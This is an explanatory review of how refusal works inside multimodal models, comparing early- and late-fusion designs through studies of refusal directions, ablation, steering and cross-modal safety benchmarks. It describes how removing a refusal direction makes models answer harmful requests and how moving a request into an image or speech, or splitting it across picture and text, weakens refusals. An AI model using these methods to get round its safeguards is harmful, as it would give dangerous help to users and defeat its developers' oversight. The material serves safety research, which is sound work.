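# Where refusal and safety behaviour live in early-fusion and late-fusion multimodal models

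## What early and late fusion mean, and how refusal is traced inside a model

A multimodal language model is an AI system that accepts images, sound or video along with text and produces an answer, usually in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Developers train these systems to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence or harassment. Much of what researchers know about how refusal works inside a model comes from text-only models. Harmful requests can also arrive as images or speech, which refusal training may not have covered.

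How the model responds to such a request may depend on how its designers connected images or audio to the language model. In a late-fusion design, a separate network called an encoder processes the image or audio and passes its output to a language model. In an early-fusion design, image or audio tokens and text tokens go through the same weights from the first layer, and the developers train the model on all of them together from the start. Refusal learned from text might transfer to images more easily under early fusion, because the same weights process both. This is hard to settle, partly because researchers use "fusion" to mean different things, and partly because they mean different things when they say refusal is located in a particular part of a network.

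### One photograph through each design

Suppose a user sends a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of a shelf of cleaning products and asks which ones to store apart. A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The question is perhaps a dozen tokens. The photograph has to become vectors of the same length before the language model can process it.

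*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a comparison of models with and without an encoder, describes a typical late-fusion set-up. Its encoder, SigLIP 2, is a pretrained vision network with 27 layers and roughly 400 million parameters. The encoder cuts the picture into squares of 16 pixels a side, 1,024 of them for this photograph, and its layers relate the squares to one another without access to the question. An adapter merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring squares into one vector, which leaves 256, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors the language model can take as input. The language model, called the backbone here, then processes the 256 image vectors and a dozen text vectors as one sequence.

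Every position in that sequence has a vector, the residual stream, which each layer of the backbone reads and adds to. Attention lets each position use information from earlier ones, so information about the bottles can reach the end of the prompt, where the model picks the first word of its answer. Many experiments on refusal take measurements at that last position.

In some models, the image never joins the sequence. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how the text positions in Flamingo, an early vision-language model, attend to separate image vectors through cross-attention layers inside the backbone. Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision also uses cross-attention. These models' backbones have no residual stream for image positions, so experiments that read or alter those positions cannot be applied to them unchanged.

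Early-fusion models have no separate encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that cuts an image into 48-by-48-pixel squares. Each square has 6,912 colour values (48 × 48 × 3). A single matrix multiplication turns these into a vector, to which the model adds the square's position. This step has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder with 550 million. Sound enters as raw 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each. The layers that process the question also do everything else, including working out that the blurry white shape is a bottle of bleach.

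Other developers turn the image into discrete tokens. *Emu3* (2024) presents a model whose image tokenizer converts a 512-by-512 picture into 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768, and the model's vocabulary includes these codes alongside words. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a newer tokenizer of the same family and needs only 1,024 tokens. Like an encoder, a tokenizer is a separately trained network in front of the language model. But the tokenizer in *Apertus 1.5* learned only to reconstruct pixels, whereas an encoder such as CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. The tokenizer's codes therefore need not carry much of what a picture means, and the shared layers have to recover it.

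### Where they meet, when they meet, and with which weights

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models to compare early and late fusion. They define early fusion as "multimodal interaction from the beginning, using almost no modality-specific parameters", with raw image patches as input. Late fusion delays the interaction to deeper layers, typically until separate components have processed each modality. A native multimodal model is trained from scratch on all modalities at once, without a pretrained language model or vision encoder. Read strictly, the definition of early fusion excludes discrete image tokens, though the paper later lists Chameleon, a discrete-token model from Meta, among early-fusion models.

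In their survey of 125 models, An and colleagues draw the line elsewhere and count LLaVA as early fusion. LLaVA is the standard example of a model that connects an encoder to a finished language model through a projector, and Shukor and colleagues would call it late fusion. Both usages are defensible, because An and colleagues measure from the start of the language model, while Shukor and colleagues measure from the start of the whole network. But a reader who carries a finding about "early fusion" from one literature to the other will apply it to the wrong kind of model.

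The terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" cover separate choices about where in the network the modalities are combined, when in training they are combined, and whether they share weights. Existing models include almost every combination of these choices. Shukor and colleagues trained late-fusion models from scratch, combining image and text early in training but deep in the network, and these models performed about as well as their early-fusion models.

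EVE, which Diao, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unveiling Encoder-Free Vision-Language Models*, uses no encoder when it answers, but it was built from a finished chat model, Vicuna-7B. Image patches go in through a light embedding layer. (A CLIP encoder served as a teacher during training, and they removed the connection afterwards.) They started from an existing model because they considered training from scratch impractical without more good image-text data. They kept Vicuna frozen through the first stage of training. When they then unfroze the whole model and trained it on images and captions, its language ability fell markedly. If adding images can weaken language ability, it may also weaken refusal, and leaving out the encoder does not prevent that. *Apertus 1.5*, subtitled "From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners", also starts from a text model, to which it feeds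 discrete image tokens.

Models can share weights between modalities to different degrees. *EVEv2* (2025), the successor to EVE, stays encoder-free but gives each modality its own components inside the network, because images had interfered with the language model's existing knowledge. Shukor and colleagues used a mixture of experts in some of their early-fusion models, with a learned router sending each token to one of several sub-networks. The router received no labels showing which tokens were images, but the experts still specialised by modality, most of all in the first and last layers. Even sharing all the weights does not guarantee that a model mixes modalities throughout. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the first 12 of the 48 layers in Gemma 4 12B process images and sound almost without regard to the accompanying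 text, much as an encoder would. Whether Chameleon keeps image and text apart internally also has to be measured.

Speech models mostly follow the late-fusion pattern. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, study five models that attach a speech front end to an already safety-trained text model. In one of them, DeSTA2.5, the text model stays frozen and also receives a transcript of the speech. Qwen2.5-Omni takes both images and sound, with a separate encoder for each. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists these as an adapted Qwen2.5-VL vision encoder and a modified Whisper-large-v3 for audio.

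Developers' labels need checking against the architecture. Qwen advertises "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" for both the 4B version of Qwen3.5 and the 9B base model. However, the code that the open-source library vLLM uses to run the model, *qwen3 5*, builds a separate vision transformer. Google DeepMind calls the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, but every size except the 12B has a separate vision encoder, which stayed frozen during pre-training.

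Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compare six adapted models, which are finished language models with an encoder added, with four natively multimodal ones. The native models are two variants of Qwen3.5-9B, plus GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B. At least three of these four keep an encoder. Comparing the two groups therefore helps show whether it matters when the modalities were combined in training, but it provides very little evidence about early fusion in the sense of shared layers from the first one up. The table classifies the models by these distinctions. It lists Pixtral as an encoder design based on Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, and SOLO as encoder-free based on Harwath and colleagues.

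| Models | Where image or sound meets text | When in training | Separate encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Emu3 | First layer, as discrete tokens | From the start | No, but a separately trained image tokenizer |
| EVE, SOLO | First layer, as image patches | EVE: after its chat model was complete | No |
| Gemma 4 12B | First layer, as patches and raw audio | From the start | No |
| Gemma 4, other sizes | Backbone input, after the encoder | During pre-training, with frozen encoders | Yes |
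| Qwen3.5 | Backbone input, after the encoder | Early, by the developer's account | Yes, in the code of vLLM |
| GLM-4.1V | Label leaves this open | Early, in the classification of Li and colleagues | Label leaves this open |
| LLaVA, Pixtral, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 | Backbone input, after encoder and projector | After the language model | Yes |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | Inside the backbone, through cross-attention | After the language model | Yes |
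| Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral, Ultravox, DeSTA2.5 | Backbone input, after a speech front end | After a safety-trained text model | Yes |

### How developers train refusal

A model that has only learned to predict the next token of web text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse in post-training. They fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, and often then reward the answers that human or automatic raters prefer. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) points out that this training uses mostly text, because unsafe images with suitable answers are much harder to collect, and that multimodal models typically inherit their refusals from the backbone and get little safety training of their own.

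Some models learn to refuse before they learn to process images or sound, and others learn afterwards, but this order does not depend on whether the model uses early or late fusion. The speech models that Foo and Lee study learned to refuse before they learned to process sound. Gemma 4 was pre-trained on images before its instruction tuning and safety work, so refusal training acted on a network that could already process images. This is true of both the 12B model, which has no encoder, and the 31B model, which has one. If images turn out to trigger refusal more reliably in Gemma 4 than in LLaVA, the order of training would be as good an explanation as the architecture.

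### The refusal direction

In the most influential account of how this training changes a model, Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the space of internal states. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises the result, removing the direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests, and adding it makes models refuse harmless ones.

The calculation is short. Choose a layer and a token position, usually the last position of the prompt. Run a set of requests that the model refuses and average the residual-stream vectors at that spot; call the average *R*. Do the same for requests that the model accepts and call that average *A*. The refusal direction is the difference between the two, scaled to length one:

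*d* = (*R* − *A*) / ‖*R* − *A*‖

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Two refused requests produce the states (4, 6) and (6, 6), with average *R* = (5, 6), and two accepted requests produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), with average *A* = (2, 2). Dividing the difference *R* − *A* = (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives *d* = (0.6, 0.8).

Now take a new request with state *x* = (6.5, 4.5). Its coordinate along the direction is *x* · *d* = 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 7.5. The refused requests average 7.8 on this scale and the accepted ones 2.8, so the new request looks like one the model will refuse. Reading a state in this way is called probing. More generally, a probe is any simple classifier trained on internal states to test whether they contain some piece of information.

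Ablation removes the component along *d*: *x* − (*x* · *d*)*d* = (6.5, 4.5) − 7.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, −1.5). The new state has a coordinate of zero along *d* and is otherwise unchanged. If the model now answers the request, its refusal depended on that component. Steering instead adds a multiple of *d*. Adding 5*d* = (3, 4) to the accepted request at (3, 1) gives (6, 5), which raises its coordinate along *d* from 2.6 to 7.6. If the direction does control refusal, the model will now refuse this harmless request.

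In the example, ablation set the coordinate to 0, but accepted requests average 2.8, so the altered state does not resemble that of an accepted request either. Because of this concern, when Li and colleagues test single units of the network, they set a unit to its average value on safe queries instead of to zero. This tests more directly what the model would have done had the input looked safe. Foo and Lee address a related problem by rescaling the ablated vector to its original length.

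A difference of averages also picks up unwanted differences between the two sets of requests. Many researchers sort requests by whether they are harmful and assume that the model refuses the harmful ones. Li and colleagues instead check the model's responses and keep only the harmful requests it refused and the safe ones it answered. Differences in phrasing can also affect the result. Foo and Lee first compared naturally phrased harmful requests with harmless ones built from templates, and removing the resulting direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered their measure of refusal by 7.10. (The measure compares, on a log scale, openers such as "Sorry" with openers such as "Sure" as the first token of the answer.) When they used naturally phrased harmless requests instead, the drop was 1.79, so much of the first drop may have come from phrasing.

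### More than one direction, and harm apart from refusal

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that more than one direction can control refusal. The researchers used gradient descent, rather than averaging, to search for a vector that meets three conditions: the model answers harmful requests when they remove the vector, refuses harmless ones when they add it, and otherwise behaves on harmless requests as it did before. They found whole cones of such vectors, in which any mixture of the basis vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They also identified directions that are independent in a stricter sense than being at right angles. Removing one of two directions at right angles in an early layer may still change how strongly later layers express the other, so they looked for directions that don't influence each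 other in this way either.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports more mixed evidence. Eleven kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, each had a distinct direction. Steering along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between more refusal and more over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Ablating one direction, however, left other components of refusal in place. Whether refusal looks like a single direction therefore appears to depend on whether one steers or ablates. If a multimodal model still refuses harmful images after a text-derived direction is ablated, the ablation may have been incomplete, so the result doesn't show that images have a separate refusal mechanism.

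A model's output can also fall between refusal and compliance. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of the text model Gemma-2-9B-IT, one ablation at layer 31 cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 75 percent. But 15 percent of the answers became deflections, which changed the subject or commented on the danger without providing the harmful content. A refusal rate based on phrases such as "I cannot" would count those deflections as compliance.

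A more important distinction is between recognising harm and refusing. *Minionese* reports 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. They could move the two independently, and in some successful jailbreaks the harmfulness signal remained while refusal disappeared. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, which makes them nearly perpendicular, at about 81 degrees apart.

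When a model complies with a harmful request that arrives as a picture, it may have failed to represent the harm internally, or it may have represented the harm without triggering a refusal. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. The first requires improving how the model represents the image, while the second requires repairing the link between an adequate representation and refusal.

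### Three senses of "where refusal lives"

A probe that can tell harmful from harmless inputs at a given layer does not show that refusal depends on that layer. Foo and Lee used a fitted direction to separate harmful from harmless speech in Qwen2.5-Omni. At every layer of the language model that they tested, a random harmful clip scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one at least 99.7 percent of the time. Yet removing the direction at layer 8 alone lowered the refusal measure by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16.

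The claim that a signal can be read at a site is thus the weakest of the three. It is also the easiest to establish, so Li and colleagues use probes only as a first filter. Their probes cut about a million candidate units per model to around two thousand. The researchers then count a unit as a safety neuron only if altering it lowers refusal more than altering control units does.

The claim that behaviour depends on a site is stronger, and supporting it takes an intervention such as ablation or steering. Even then, the result may depend on which behaviour is measured. In Foo and Lee's experiments, removing a direction shifted a measure based on the first token of the answer by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75 percent of the original refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and none in DeSTA2.5.

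A site computes refusal if the network takes in something else there and produces the decision to refuse. Ablating one layer does not establish that the layer computes refusal, because it may only pass along what earlier layers worked out. Nor does it rule out that refusal is computed at another layer. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the refusal measure fell by 6.01, nearly as much as when they removed the direction at layer 16 alone. Later layers may have been repairing the damage whenever a single early layer lost its direction. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the test cannot show whether this happened, and Foo and Lee decline to say where refusal is computed.

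The strongest claim requires tracing the chain of components that leads from the input to the decision, which researchers call a circuit. In 2025, Lin and colleagues described extracting such circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. They left out unified models like Chameleon because they knew of no studies that had examined their internals this way.

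## Behavioural tests of refusal across text, images and generated output

The most direct way to test whether refusal extends to images is to give a model the same harmful request in words and in pictures, and count how often it refuses each version. But a picture almost always comes with some text, and if that text is also harmful, the model may be refusing because of the text alone. Li and colleagues designed their tests to address this problem and ran them on the six adapted and four natively multimodal models introduced above.

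### Harmful words, harmful pictures and a neutral query

The tests use 472 harmful intents from two public collections, 370 from MM-SafetyBench and 102 from HarmBench. Each model receives every intent in 24 versions, which combine three kinds of text with eight image conditions. The text is the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral query that asks for the steps of the activity in the picture. The image conditions are no image, a blank square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written out as an image in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. This makes about 11,300 trials per model.

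GPT-4o judged the responses, with instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it gave only warnings or avoided the request. Deflections like Gemma-2's in the previous section therefore raise the refusal rate here.

The neutral query isolates the picture's effect because its wording is harmless and never changes. If a model lists the steps for a photograph of someone baking bread but declines for a picture of an assault, the picture must have caused the refusal. The unrelated question is a weaker test because the picture has no bearing on the answer. A model shown a disturbing photograph and asked for the boiling point of water can answer without helping anyone do harm.

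The group averages below are a calculation from the refusal rates in the paper's tables, which list each model separately.

| Text | Image | Six adapted models, average | Four native models, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | None | 92% | 93% | 79–100% |
| Harmful request | Harmful picture | 91% | 91% | 68–100% |
| Harmless question | None | 3% | 2% | 1–6% |
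| Harmless question | Ordinary photograph | 16% | 11% | 2–37% |
| Harmless question | Harmful picture | 21% | 14% | 4–42% |
| Harmless question | Harmful words in plain type | 38% | 16% | 11–60% |
| Neutral query | Harmful picture | 68% | 61% | 10–93% |
| Neutral query | Harmful words in plain type | 87% | 89% | 62–100% |

Nearly every model refused harmful text, and adding a harmful picture lowered the average refusal rate by less than two percentage points. The rate was high partly because Li and colleagues kept an intent only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text. This removed more than half of the 992 candidates that had passed an earlier quality check. The average for plain text could therefore hardly have been below 80 percent, and the results do not extend to requests that models refuse only some of the time.

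Two models reacted to images in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 91 percent of the harmful requests as plain text but 77 percent when a harmful picture came with them. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the picture first. Qwen3-VL-2B refused least often without an image, at 86 percent, and even a blank square raised its rate to 96 percent.

With the harmless question, the average refusal rate over all ten models was about 3 percent without an image, 14 percent with an ordinary photograph and 18 percent with a harmful image. Most of the increase therefore came from adding an unrelated photograph, not from harmful content. InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the ordinary photograph than with the harmful image. The clearest exception is Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 9 percent of the time with an ordinary photograph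 and 25 percent with a harmful image. Some of the replies counted as refusals may be complaints that the picture has nothing to do with the question, which a judge could mistake for refusals.

Li and colleagues conclude from these low figures that harmful images alone rarely trigger refusal. That seems too strong, because the models refused the neutral query 65 percent of the time on average when the answer depended on the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B each came within ten points of their own refusal rates for harmful text. The weakness is real in the other models, which fell much further short.

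Replacing the harmful picture with the harmful words in plain type raised the average refusal rate for the neutral query to 88 percent. The researchers infer that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read out of the image, which is consistent with their later finding that the units most responsible for refusal are ones they found with text. Another, simpler explanation is that a sentence states exactly what someone wants, while a picture of a scene can be interpreted innocently. Qwen3.5-9B refused every time when the neutral query asked about the words, but only 11 percent of the time when the words accompanied an unrelated harmless question, so a model can read the words and still take account of the question.

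The paper gives neutral-query results for harmful pictures and harmful words, but not for ordinary photographs. So some of the 65 percent could come from models rejecting the query itself, for instance because the picture shows no obvious activity.

### Ten models are too few to compare the designs

The neutral query with a harmful image is the test that best isolates the effect of the picture. Adapted models averaged 68 percent on it and native models 61 percent. Native models should have scored higher if joint training carries refusal over to images, but the seven-point difference is not robust enough to count against that hypothesis.

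The native group includes Qwen3.5-9B twice, once with its step-by-step "thinking" mode and once without. It refused 93 percent of the time without thinking and 51 percent with it, a 42-point gap that is six times the gap between the groups. The native average is 64 percent if only the non-thinking version is counted and 50 percent if only the thinking version is. Keeping both versions but leaving out GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which refused 10 percent of the time, raises the average to 78 percent, well above the adapted models. GLM also refused the fewest harmful requests in plain text, so its low score may reflect weak refusal training in general.

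The results also cluster by developer. Qwen's adapted 8- and 32-billion-parameter models and its native 9-billion-parameter model without thinking all scored between 89 and 93 percent, while the two InternVL models, also adapted, scored 55 and 58 percent. If Qwen used similar safety data for all three models, that would explain the pattern better than how they combine images with text. Because most of the native models keep an encoder, even a large, stable difference between native and adapted models would have been weak evidence about early fusion.

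### Moving a request from words into a picture

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared text-only versions of 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with versions that express the same meaning through a combination of text and image. The picture in these combined versions carries part of the meaning, whereas in Li and colleagues' tests with a harmful request it was added to text that was already complete.

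| Model | Refusal rate, text only | Refusal rate, text and image | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The four open models, all adapted, lost 31.61 percentage points on average. The drops were similar in percentage points, but LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly all of its refusals, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash lost just under a third of theirs. OpenAI and Google have not published enough about these two models to classify them as early-fusion or late-fusion, so their smaller proportional loss is not evidence for either design.

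A model might fail to refuse because it misunderstood the combined request. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the intent of the two versions of each harmful request, and these judges rated it as the same in 97 and 98 percent of cases. They also had GPT-5.4-mini sort the answers that were not refusals by whether they addressed the request, addressed it partly, or went off topic. Between 83 and 98 percent, depending on the model, addressed it at least partly. The researchers conclude that the models understood the requests but the safety mechanism failed.

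The first check tests the requests more than the models, because LLaVA-1.5 is much weaker than GPT-5.4-mini and may not be able to match a picture to a sentence even when GPT-5.4-mini can. The second check is more relevant, but much of its support comes from partial answers. For LLaVA-NeXT, 25 percent of the answers addressed the request fully and 69 percent only partly. More importantly, a model can answer on the right subject without recognising that the request is harmful. The checks make it unlikely that the models were simply confused, but they do not show whether the models recognised the harm.

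*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that recognition fails for some kinds of input. The researchers collected 8,187 pairs of images and texts, and human annotators rated the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Models classified about 90 percent of the pairs correctly when both parts were plainly unsafe. Accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 percent when each part was innocent and only the combination was unsafe, as with a photograph of a rooftop and a remark that hints at self-harm only in that setting. In 34 percent of the errors on pairs where image and text had to be read together, the model had classified both parts correctly on their own.

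These results concern classification, and a model may behave differently when it answers a user. But they suggest that models fail to refuse different inputs for different reasons. A model may well recognise that a picture shows something plainly harmful and answer anyway, but it often doesn't recognise harm that arises only from the combination of picture and text.

Adding an image does not always weaken refusal. Professional red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers to find weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts, half with images and half with equivalent text alone. Human raters found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 27 percent of the prompts with images and 26 percent of those without. The rates were also close for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 19 to 20 percent, and Qwen Omni, at 35 and 34 percent. For Pixtral Large, text alone was more effective, with 60 percent against 50. One likely reason these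 results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues is that the red-teamers were trying to get past refusals in both formats, so the text prompts already met less refusal for an image to weaken. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also declined outright less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had on the same prompts, so a ranking from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### Speech and developers' own figures

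Speech can be compared with text more cleanly than pictures can, because a recording can contain exactly the same words. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, turned 1,400 unsafe prompts into speech with a single synthetic voice and played them to Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2-Audio. They counted only replies that showed the model had understood the recording, so that mishearing was not mistaken for refusal.

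Phi-4 refused 50 percent of the prompts it understood, and Qwen2-Audio refused 46 percent. Most of their other answers were harmless, and only 10 and 11 percent of the prompts, respectively, received unsafe answers. The difference between refusing and being safe was greatest for controversial topics, where Phi-4 refused 10 percent of prompts and gave unsafe answers to 1 percent. Safety worsened from text to speech by 22 percent for Phi-4 and 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio, according to the researchers' measure.

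Aloufi and colleagues attribute such differences to the way audio enters the language model, but their data cannot establish this because both models are late-fusion designs. Qwen2-Audio feeds continuous speech features into a language model through learned adapters, and Phi-4 does so through a projection. The researchers did not test any of the systems they classify as "audio-native", in which speech tokens take part directly in the model's reasoning.

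Developers could run much better comparisons because they know how they built and trained their models, but their public reports rarely let readers make one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests image input with disallowed requests that combine text and images, and reports the share of safe responses. OpenAI found that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a decline on hate that was not statistically significant. The card's vision section has no text-only version of the same requests. Its other safety tests use different prompts, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so any difference between the scores would mostly reflect how difficult the prompts were.

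Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety and performance summaries, has separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, the Gemini 3.8 Audio models and the image generator Nano Banana 2.1. Because these cards cover different models, comparing their safety scores does not show how one model's refusals change with the form of the request.

Scores also depend heavily on how adversarial the test is. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found strong results on standard benchmarks, but every model became substantially less safe under adversarial testing, both with text alone and with images. A high score on a developer's image test therefore does not contradict the much lower refusal rates that Zhang and colleagues measured.

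### Refusing in words and declining to draw

A model that also produces images might decline to describe something in words but still draw it. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial systems and a dozen open models that handle both text and images, often called unified models. Its 6,802 test cases cover seven tasks. Four require an image: drawing from a description, editing a picture, merging two pictures, and editing over several turns. Three require text in response to a written request, a request rendered as an image, or a picture with a question about it. Three AI judges decided whether each output was harmful, and their average ratings correlated closely with those of human annotators (*r* = 0.96).

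GPT-5 gave harmful text in 6 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the task, and harmful images in 26 to 35 percent. Its averages, calculated from the paper's table, are 8 percent for text and 30 percent for images. The paper's prose instead gives 33 percent for images, which is Gemini's average for text. Gemini's rates were 26 to 36 percent for text and 44 to 54 percent for images, but the text came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

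Lee and colleagues used the same list of harmful outcomes for all four image tasks and a separate list for all three text tasks. The two lists cover partly different kinds of harm. For example, cybersecurity appears only in the text tasks, and violations of legal rights only in the image tasks. This difference may explain some of the gap between 8 and 30 percent.

The researchers distinguished refusals written by the model from blocks by the surrounding system, which returned an error or nothing. For requests for text, GPT-5 usually wrote its own refusals, while Gemini's came mostly from the surrounding system. For requests for images, neither model wrote any refusals, and every block came from the surrounding system.

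OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a system card from April 2026, describes safety classifiers that check a request before it reaches the image model, and a separate multimodal model that then monitors both the inputs and the finished picture. For the successor, described in *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI measured how well this whole chain works on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. That is the figure that matters to users, but it gives little information about whether the image model itself would refuse, since a good classifier can make up for an image model that never does.

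Lee and colleagues saw no refusals and no working filters in the open models, which makes it easier to compare the models themselves. Some generate images inside the same network that writes text. Others pass instructions to a separate diffusion network, which forms an image by removing noise step by step. The table gives the share of harmful outputs for five of the open models.

| Model | How it produces images | Written request, text answer | Request rendered as an image, text answer | Written request, image answer |
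|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | Predicts image tokens in the same network | 50% | 23% | 64% |
| Show-o | Diffusion on image tokens in the same network | 16% | 0% | 61% |
| BLIP3-o | Separate diffusion network, frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48% | 48% | 62% |
| UniPic2.0 | Separate diffusion network, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48% | 48% | 65% |
| SEED-X | Separate diffusion network, Llama 2-based language model | 45% | 9% | 58% |

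For image output, the design made little difference. Janus-Pro and Show-o, which generate images within the same network, averaged 62 percent. Seven models with a separate generator averaged 59 percent, ranging from 43 percent for Nexus-GEN to 73 percent for Qwen-Image. These averages were calculated from the paper's table and model descriptions, because the paper does not group its results by architecture. Neither group showed evidence of refusal training for image requests, so a shared network had little to carry over.

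When the output is text, how often a model gives harmful answers seems to depend mostly on its underlying language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own gave harmful answers to 49 percent of written requests, 47 percent of rendered ones and 44 percent of questions about pictures. BLIP3-o, which adds an image generator to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and keeps that model's weights frozen, scored 48, 48 and 45 percent, as expected if the generator does not affect the model's text answers. The Show-o series also suggests that the language model matters. The first version used Phi-1.5, a small language model, and gave harmful answers to 16 percent of written requests. Show-o2 switched to a Qwen2.5 model, and the rate rose to 54 percent.

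Show-o's low score, however, probably reflects an inability to read the rendered requests or do what they asked, rather than good safety. It gave no harmful answers to these requests, but its average risk rating was exactly 1, the rating for a harmless answer. A refusal scores 0, so Show-o never refused. The low scores of Janus-Pro and SEED-X on the same task may have a similar cause. Lee and colleagues explain another surprising result the same way. When asked to merge two pictures, the open models produced harmful results less often than the commercial ones (28 against 39 percent), apparently because they often failed to follow the instructions.

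Janus-Pro would be a good model for studying whether one mechanism can govern both text and image output. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) uses it for a safety experiment because it handles text and images as one sequence of tokens. Its answer can begin with a refusal in words or with the special token that starts an image, and after the researchers trained it to refuse certain image requests, every reply took one of these two forms. In such a model, refusing to draw and refusing to explain are both next-token predictions. In a system that hands drawing to a separate network, the only comparable shared step is the language model's decision whether to pass the request on. The researchers also tested the model's drawing with the refusal step removed, since a model that declines to draw something may still be able to draw it.

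### What a refusal rate leaves unexplained

Three of these studies tested how Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers harmful requests. It refused 91 percent of harmful text requests in Li and colleagues' tests and 82 percent in those of Zhang and colleagues, while Lee and colleagues reported no refusals and harmful answers to about half of their written requests. Li and colleagues selected requests that most models refuse, and Lee and colleagues phrased theirs as ordinary-looking tasks. Refusal rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared as though they measured a fixed property of the model.

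Refusal rates depend as much on the instructions a model receives as on the choice of requests. Palaskar and colleagues changed only the instructions that came with each request, and Gemini 1.5's refusals fell from 62 to 10 percent for borderline requests, which deserved a helpful answer, and from 91 to 54 percent for unsafe ones. The weights did not change, so neither did the place where they carry refusal. Likewise, if two models are deployed with different hidden instructions, a difference in their refusal rates need not mean that their weights carry refusal in different places.

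Differences in training are harder to control for. LLaVA-1.5 refused almost none of the combined requests and Gemma-4-31B refused 89 percent of harmful pictures under the neutral query, but the models differ in size, age, language model and amount of safety training, as well as in when their developers introduced images. None of these studies compares an early-fusion and a late-fusion model with the same language data and the same refusal examples. Shukor and colleagues trained closely matched models of both kinds, but compared how well they learned and did not test refusal.

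Even two perfectly matched models with the same refusal rate may differ in whether they recognised the harm in the pictures they failed to refuse. Asking each model to describe the pictures would help, because a model that cannot name what a picture shows has probably not recognised the danger in it. But a correct description shows only that the information was available when the model described the picture. Finding out whether the same information reaches the point where the model begins a refusal requires examining its hidden states.

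## Measurements of how images and text mix in the two designs

Refusal learned from text should extend to images most easily if a photograph of a fight and a sentence describing it produce similar internal states. Shared weights do not guarantee this, because a layer can respond to image states with some of its weights and to text states with others, and the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, enough to represent the two separately.

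Several groups have measured how much image and text states mix. None of them tested harmful requests or measured refusal, so their results bear on safety only indirectly. The closest they came to a safety finding was by accident, when Chameleon-34B refused to complete the sentence "This animal is a" for photographs of animals and the researchers had to reword the prompt.

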